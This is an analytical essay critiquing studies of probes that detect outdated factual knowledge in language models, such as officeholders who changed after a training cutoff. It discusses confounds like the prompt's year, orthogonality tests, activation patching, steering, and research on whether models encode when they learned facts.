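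Elbadry and colleagues built a dataset of 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts in four relations: head of government, head coach, chairperson and owner. Each fact has a holder timeline with exact dates, taken from a Wikidata copy of 27 April 2026, and each question names a year between 2010 and 2026. They put the questions to six instruction-trained models with two to nine billion parameters and compared the answers with the timelines. Their main analysis uses five states, shown here with their examples from Llama 2:

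| State | Drifted? | Model's answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | no | the right holder | Bank of England, 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | no | a holder who had left by the cutoff | Dynabook's owner, 2020: Toshiba (correct: Sharp) |
| Stale recall | yes | a holder who had left by the cutoff | Paris Saint-Germain, 2026: Tuchel (correct: Luis Enrique) |
| Obsolete-current | yes | the holder at the cutoff | Pennsylvania, 2024: Wolf (correct: Shapiro) |
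| Confabulation | yes | nobody in the timeline | NK Lokomotiva, 2026: Bilić (correct: Jelavić) |

The table follows the rules in the paper's appendix. The main text describes stale recall as naming a holder who was correct during training, which suggests an answer that was right at the cutoff and has since gone out of date. But "Tuchel" was outdated before Llama 2's cutoff, because Thomas Tuchel left Paris Saint-Germain in December 2020 and Galtier was the coach at the cutoff. Obsolete-current is the clearer case of a stored fact going out of date, as when Llama 2 names Wolf.

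The paper also defines drift in two ways. In the main text, a fact has drifted if its answer at the model's cutoff differs from its answer in the 2026 copy of Wikidata, whatever year the question names. In the appendix, a question counts as drifted if the officeholder in the year asked about took office after the cutoff. The definitions give different results for a question about Pennsylvania's governor in 2014. For Llama 2, the question counts as drifted under the first definition because Wolf, the governor at the model's cutoff, has since left office. It doesn't count under the second because the governor in 2014 took office in 2011. The experiments fit the second definition better, since Elbadry and colleagues say that, by construction, drifted cases are concentrated in years after the cutoff.

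Under both definitions, the label depends on the question, the timeline and the cutoff date, not on what the model answers or has learned. Qwen2.5 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2 share a cutoff of June 2024 and have almost the same number of drifted cases (263, 262 and 257), although they gave very different answers.

The six models made up 52% to 86% of their answers to drifted questions and named the holder at the cutoff in only 7% to 21%. So for most drifted questions, there is no sign that the model had stored the answer that later went out of date. For example, Llama 2 may never have learned who coached NK Lokomotiva, a small Croatian club, in any year. A probe that identifies drifted questions may therefore rely little on stored facts.

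### The year in the prompt

Under the appendix's definition, a question about a year before the cutoff can never count as drifted. A probe can therefore do well by detecting a late year in the prompt, without using any information about the post. To avoid this confound, Elbadry and colleagues trained and tested probes only on questions about years after each model's cutoff. They also didn't split questions about the same fact between the training and test data.

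| Model | Training cutoff | AUROC, all years | AUROC, years after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The restriction lowered the AUROC by 0.07 on average. It also changed which layer was best in five of the six models, so without it the researchers would have studied the wrong layers in those models. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, the best layer moved from 10 to 33.

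Even with this restriction, the year still helps predict drift, because a post is more likely to have a new holder by 2026 than by 2024. The results in the last column are highest for the model with the earliest cutoff, which has up to four years of questions left, and lowest for the three models that have at most two. This pattern fits a probe that still partly relies on the year, although probes for the models with late cutoffs also have fewer drifted examples to train on.

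The relation gives a further clue. All four relations can change, but coaches change more often than owners. The first column below gives yearly turnover rates, invented for illustration. The other columns show the share of posts that would have changed hands by each year after the cutoff at those rates.

| Relation (yearly turnover) | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head coach (50%) | 50% | 75% | 88% |
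| Head of government (25%) | 25% | 44% | 58% |
| Chairperson (20%) | 20% | 36% | 49% |
| Owner (5%) | 5% | 10% | 14% |

With equal numbers of questions in all twelve cells, ranking the questions by these shares, which requires only the relation and the year, gives an AUROC of about 0.80. That is close to the results for the three models with the June 2024 cutoff. Splitting the data so that no fact appears in both the training and test sets doesn't remove these clues, because both sets contain the same relations and years. Knowing how long the holder had served by the cutoff, or how often a particular club had dismissed coaches before, could raise the AUROC further.

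Llama 2's score of 0.95 is harder to reach by forecasting, because many dismissals and election results are unpredictable. Part of the score may come from how the questions were selected, or from later text, since some of the data Meta used for Llama 2's final training dates from as late as July 2023. A baseline that receives only the relation, the year and the post's history up to the cutoff would show how much of the score those inputs leave unexplained.

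### Why other methods score near chance

Elbadry and colleagues compared their probe with eleven other methods. Some use only the model's output, such as the entropy of the next-token probabilities or semantic entropy. Others use its activations, such as SAPLMA, a classifier trained to recognise false statements. The other methods' average AUROC for drift was between 0.49 and 0.57, compared with 0.89 for the drift probe.

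The drift probe was trained on the labels used in the test, whereas the other methods were designed to find uncertain or incorrect answers. When Elbadry and colleagues trained a SAPLMA-style classifier on the drift labels, its average rose from 0.53 to 0.82. Most of the drift probe's advantage therefore comes from training on those labels.

The models' low accuracy is another reason for the near-chance results. Over the whole dataset, the models correctly answered only 8% to 24% of the questions that had not drifted. If they answered every drifted question incorrectly, a method that identified every wrong answer perfectly would still have a drift AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.62, because most answers in both groups would be wrong. The eleven methods could therefore be good at recognising errors and still score near chance at detecting drift.

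Elbadry and colleagues' figures suggest that entropy gives some indication of whether an answer is stale, although their paper concludes that such methods cannot detect drift because of how the model represents it. The average entropy was 1.12 for stable-correct answers, 1.99 for stale recall and 2.93 for confabulations. About 31% of stale answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer, whereas the figure would be 50% if entropy carried no information about the difference. Entropy is still a poor filter, since many stale answers get through.

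### Is drift separate from correctness and uncertainty?

To support their explanation, Elbadry and colleagues trained two more probes, one for whether the answer is correct and one for uncertainty. A linear probe's weights form a direction in activation space, and two directions are orthogonal, or at right angles, if their cosine similarity is zero. The cosine similarity between the drift direction and each of the other two was at most 0.14 in absolute value.

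They also removed the other two directions from the activations and trained the drift probe again:

h⊥ = h − W (WᵀW)⁻¹ Wᵀ h

Here h is the activation vector, and the two columns of W are the weights of the correctness and uncertainty probes. The term after the minus sign is the part of h that lies in the plane spanned by these two directions, and h⊥ is what remains. For example, in two dimensions, removing the horizontal direction from the vector (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). If the drift probe had relied on a mixture of correctness and uncertainty, and the model held that information nowhere else, the new probe would have failed. But its AUROC changed by at most 0.001. Removing ten directions for each property, one after another, changed it by at most 0.012.

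These results show that the probe works without those directions, but they are weak evidence that the properties are independent. An activation vector in a seven-billion-parameter model has thousands of dimensions, and a newly trained probe can use any that remain. Removing two random directions also left the AUROC almost unchanged.

Two probes can have nearly orthogonal weights even when the properties they detect are related. Correctness and uncertainty are known to be related, and the scores of their probes had a correlation of −0.13 to −0.40, so answers that scored higher on uncertainty tended to score lower on correctness. The cosine similarity of the two probes' directions was at most 0.15 in absolute value.

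A simpler way to find a direction is to subtract one group's average activation from another's. The drift direction found this way had a cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.60 with the uncertainty direction and −0.15 to −0.45 with the correctness direction. So on average, drifted questions differed from the others partly in the direction of more uncertain and less accurate answers. Elbadry and colleagues attribute this overlap to other features, such as how familiar the subject is, and think the trained probes filter these features out.

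Even complete independence from correctness wouldn't show what the drift probe detects. The years since the cutoff and the usual turnover of a post may also have little to do with whether a model answers correctly, so a forecast based on them could be just as orthogonal to correctness.

### The same prompts in different models

To check whether their probe was detecting properties of the question instead of the model's knowledge, Elbadry and colleagues gave two models the same prompts about posts that changed hands between the models' cutoffs. For example, Josh Shapiro became governor of Pennsylvania in January 2023, after Llama 2's cutoff but before Qwen2.5's. A question about the governor in 2024 therefore counts as drifted for Llama 2 but not for Qwen2.5.

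Each model had its own drift probe. Across twelve pairs of models, the probe for the model with the earlier cutoff gave the higher score on 97.5% to 99.8% of the prompts. Elbadry and colleagues argue that this result rules out every explanation based on the input, because only the model's internal state varied.

But Elbadry and colleagues also trained the probes on different labels, based on September 2022 for Llama 2 and June 2024 for Qwen2.5. The two sets of labels differ for every prompt in this experiment, so two probes that each reproduce their own labels well will give different scores, regardless of how they do it.

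Two simple classifiers that read only the year in the question, one trained on each set of labels, would produce the same result as the experiment without a language model. With Llama 2's labels, many questions about 2024 count as drifted, so the first classifier learns to give that year a high score. With Qwen2.5's labels, none of them do, because the dataset leaves out changes in the middle of the year asked about, so the second classifier learns to give 2024 a low score. The first therefore does better than the second on the question about Pennsylvania, though neither uses any information about governors.

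The experiment also brings back the confound that restricting it to later years was meant to remove, because 2024 is after one model's cutoff but not clearly after the other's. Models do represent whether a year is past or future. Van Adrichem and colleagues found the direction for this in OLMo 2 7B, and swapping it between prompts worked in early layers even when the four-digit number wasn't being used as a date. A drift probe that used such a direction would detect something specific to the model, but it would be information about the year rather than about who governs Pennsylvania.

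The comparison of Llama 2 with Qwen2.5 uses 985 prompts, but a test set of 20% of the data has only about 700, so some of the prompts must also have been in the probes' training data. The very high agreement may partly reflect labels the probes were trained on.

#### A control with swapped labels

To separate the two explanations, one could train a new probe on Llama 2's activations but with the labels for a June 2024 cutoff, using only questions about 2025 and 2026. None of these papers reports this control. In it, a post whose current holder started in 2023 would count as not drifted, and one whose holder started in 2025 as drifted. Llama 2's stored knowledge should include neither change, so the probe could not use it to tell the two cases apart.

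If this probe did about as well as those of the three models that really have a June 2024 cutoff (0.83 to 0.85), the original probes would be using clues such as the year, the relation and how often the post's holder changes, rather than what the models know. If it did much worse, that would be good evidence that the original probes detect something specific to each model's knowledge.

It would be useful to repeat the cross-cutoff experiment with a text-only classifier in the style of Zhang and Choi, trained on each model's labels. If it also scored about 0.98 without access to activations, the experiment would provide no evidence about model internals.

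Suppose two clubs look the same in all the text from before the cutoff, and one of them then dismisses its coach. The model's activations contain no information about which one did, so a valid probe must give both the same score. No control can remove this limit. A probe could detect whether a model has learned about a change, which would be useful for comparing versions of a model but wouldn't reveal what the newest version has missed.

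### From the year token to the answer

Elbadry and colleagues also traced how the year affects the answer, using activation patching on pairs of prompts that differ only in the year. One prompt of each pair, the clean one, produced the right holder, while the other year called for a different holder. They copied one activation at a time from the clean run into the other run and measured

recovery = (d_patched − d_other) / (d_clean − d_other)

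where d is the score, or logit, of the clean prompt's answer minus that of the other answer. A recovery of 1 means that the patch fully restored the preference for the clean answer, and 0 means that it had no effect.

Patching the year itself gave a recovery of about 1 in the first half of the layers. In Llama 2, recovery fell below 0.05 by layer 19, so the information had moved by then. In Llama 2 and Mistral, the information moved to the last token of the subject's name, where recovery reached 1.06 and 0.94, respectively. This fits the lookup that Park and colleagues proposed, in which a subject in a given year acts almost as a separate entity. In the other four models, patching the subject restored almost nothing (at most 0.012), and the year affected the answer through the last token of the prompt. Elbadry and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' chat formats, which put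 several more tokens between the question and the answer.

These results also matter for the probe because it reads the vector at the first word of the model's answer, after the model has combined the year with the subject and relation. That vector can therefore contain all the information needed for a forecast.

In another test, they measured how much each layer's MLP contributed to the score of the model's chosen answer. The pattern across layers was similar for stale recall and confabulation, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.997. They take this to explain why a model's confidence can't separate outdated answers from made-up ones. But the comparison doesn't show whether correct answers produce the same pattern. If they do, the similarity only reflects how these models produce any name. A separate probe did distinguish stale recall from confabulation, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99, although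 Qwen2.5 had only 18 cases of stale recall in the dataset.

### Removing and adding the direction

If a model used a drift signal, removing it should change some answers. To test this, Elbadry and colleagues took the average activation for stale recall within the head-of-government relation and subtracted the average for stable-correct answers to get a direction. In one intervention they removed this direction, and in another they added it with a strength equal to the average length of the activation vectors. The last two columns show the resulting change in the logits for cases of stale recall.

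| Model | Answers changed by removing it | Stale answer's logit after adding it | Current holder's logit after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 300 | −3.50 | +0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 23 of 258 | −3.56 | +0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 of 275 | −1.74 | +0.72 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 237 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | not tested | −2.70 | +0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B | not tested | −6.51 | +4.04 |

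Removing the direction changed no answers in Llama 2 and fewer than one in ten in the other three models tested, so these models hardly use it when they answer normally.

Adding the direction lowered the stale answer's score in all five models tested and raised the current holder's score, though barely in Llama 2. An addition this large might lower the leading answer's score whatever its direction, because that score starts out highest. Elbadry and colleagues compared it with the opposite direction, which lowered both scores. A random direction of the same length would be a better comparison, because random directions changed many answers in Hossain and colleagues' experiments.

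Adding the direction had similar effects when the model's answer was correct, not stale. It lowered the correct holder's score and, in three of five models, raised the scores of past holders. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the direction represents competition between holders, meaning how highly the model scored other names, rather than staleness specifically.

That conclusion is much more modest than the paper's main claim, but it suggests how a probe could predict drift without information about the future. A club that often dismisses its coach has many former coaches in the training text, so several names compete when the model answers. The same club is also more likely to have changed coach again since the cutoff. A probe that detects this competition could therefore predict drift because it is detecting high turnover.

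This explanation is tentative. The steering direction comes from group averages in one relation and differs from the drift probe's direction, so the two may represent different things. Hossain and colleagues' conflict detector also did worse than one might expect if competition between holders were easy to detect.

### When the model learned a fact

A model might still contain information about when it learned something. This is hard to study in pretraining because people outside the developer usually don't know the order of the text. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, created a known order by training Llama 3.2 1B further in six stages, each with questions and answers about different people.

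The people were historical figures, but the researchers replaced each name with a random string of letters so the model couldn't use facts about them from its earlier training. A typical question was when one of these renamed people was born, and the answer was "1st century BC". The researchers trained the model on each stage's data five times before starting the next. They then gave it a new kind of question, such as what one of the invented names means, and recorded its activations.

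The average activations for the six groups lay along a line in the order of training. A linear probe distinguished names from the first and last stages with over 90% accuracy, including names it hadn't been trained on. Neighbouring stages were harder to separate. The effect also appeared in small Qwen2.5 models and in Llama 3.1 8B, where a lighter form of training gave about 85% accuracy.

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model again on one of the earlier groups, that group moved to the most recent end of the line, so a group's position depends more on when the model last saw it than on when it first did. Training on a group 15 times instead of five also moved it toward the recent end, so the position reflects the amount of training as well as recency.

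Recency can't be the whole explanation either. After the six stages, the model was trained on all the groups mixed together, 30 times, so that every name was equally recent. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63% but stayed above the 50% expected from guessing. It was 50% when the model had received only the mixed training.

They also checked whether the probe was only detecting the model's confidence or the size of its activations. They selected training examples so that the early and late groups had matching distributions of six activation statistics and, in a separate test, of seven output statistics. At most token positions, this reduced accuracy no more than a random selection of the same size did. They have not identified what the probe is detecting.

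The signal is much weaker for individual facts than for people. In one experiment, every person appeared in both training stages, but with different questions in each. A probe could tell in which stage the model had seen a particular question only about 60% of the time, and this ability disappeared after mixed training. For questions about a head coach, a probe would have to rely on the signal for the individual fact, because the club appears in text from every year.

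#### Why order of learning isn't the date of a fact

The position of a name on this line is unrelated to when the person lived, so someone born in the first century BC can appear in the last stage and someone born in 1950 in the first. When a fact was true, when somebody wrote it down and when a model processed it are separate dates.

Developers ordinarily shuffle pretraining text, so a model may train on an article about Luis Enrique's appointment before one that calls Tuchel the coach. The last name it was trained on is therefore not necessarily the current coach's. A long-serving former coach could also look recent simply because he appears so often in the training text.

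The order in which a model sees text is more closely related to the text's date when developers train the model in stages and use newer text later. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a hint of this in OLMo 2. After the first stage of pretraining, the current year implied by the model's verb tenses was 2021 for the smaller model and 2022 for the larger one. After the second stage, which used different text, the years were 2023 and 2024. But the data explains the shift, since simple counts of years and tenses in each stage's text moved in the same direction.

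If a developer updated a model with a year of new articles, a recency probe might help identify the positions those articles covered. These would include positions whose holder hadn't changed, because a new article about a sitting governor also counts as recent exposure. The probe also couldn't detect a change that happened after the update, so it would treat Galtier's last article before the cutoff as recent whether or not he still had the job.

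Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a model to report which of two stages a name came from, and it was right about 80% of the time for names not used in this extra training. The model itself can therefore access this information, at least after training for that purpose. The researchers do not claim that models use it when answering ordinary questions.
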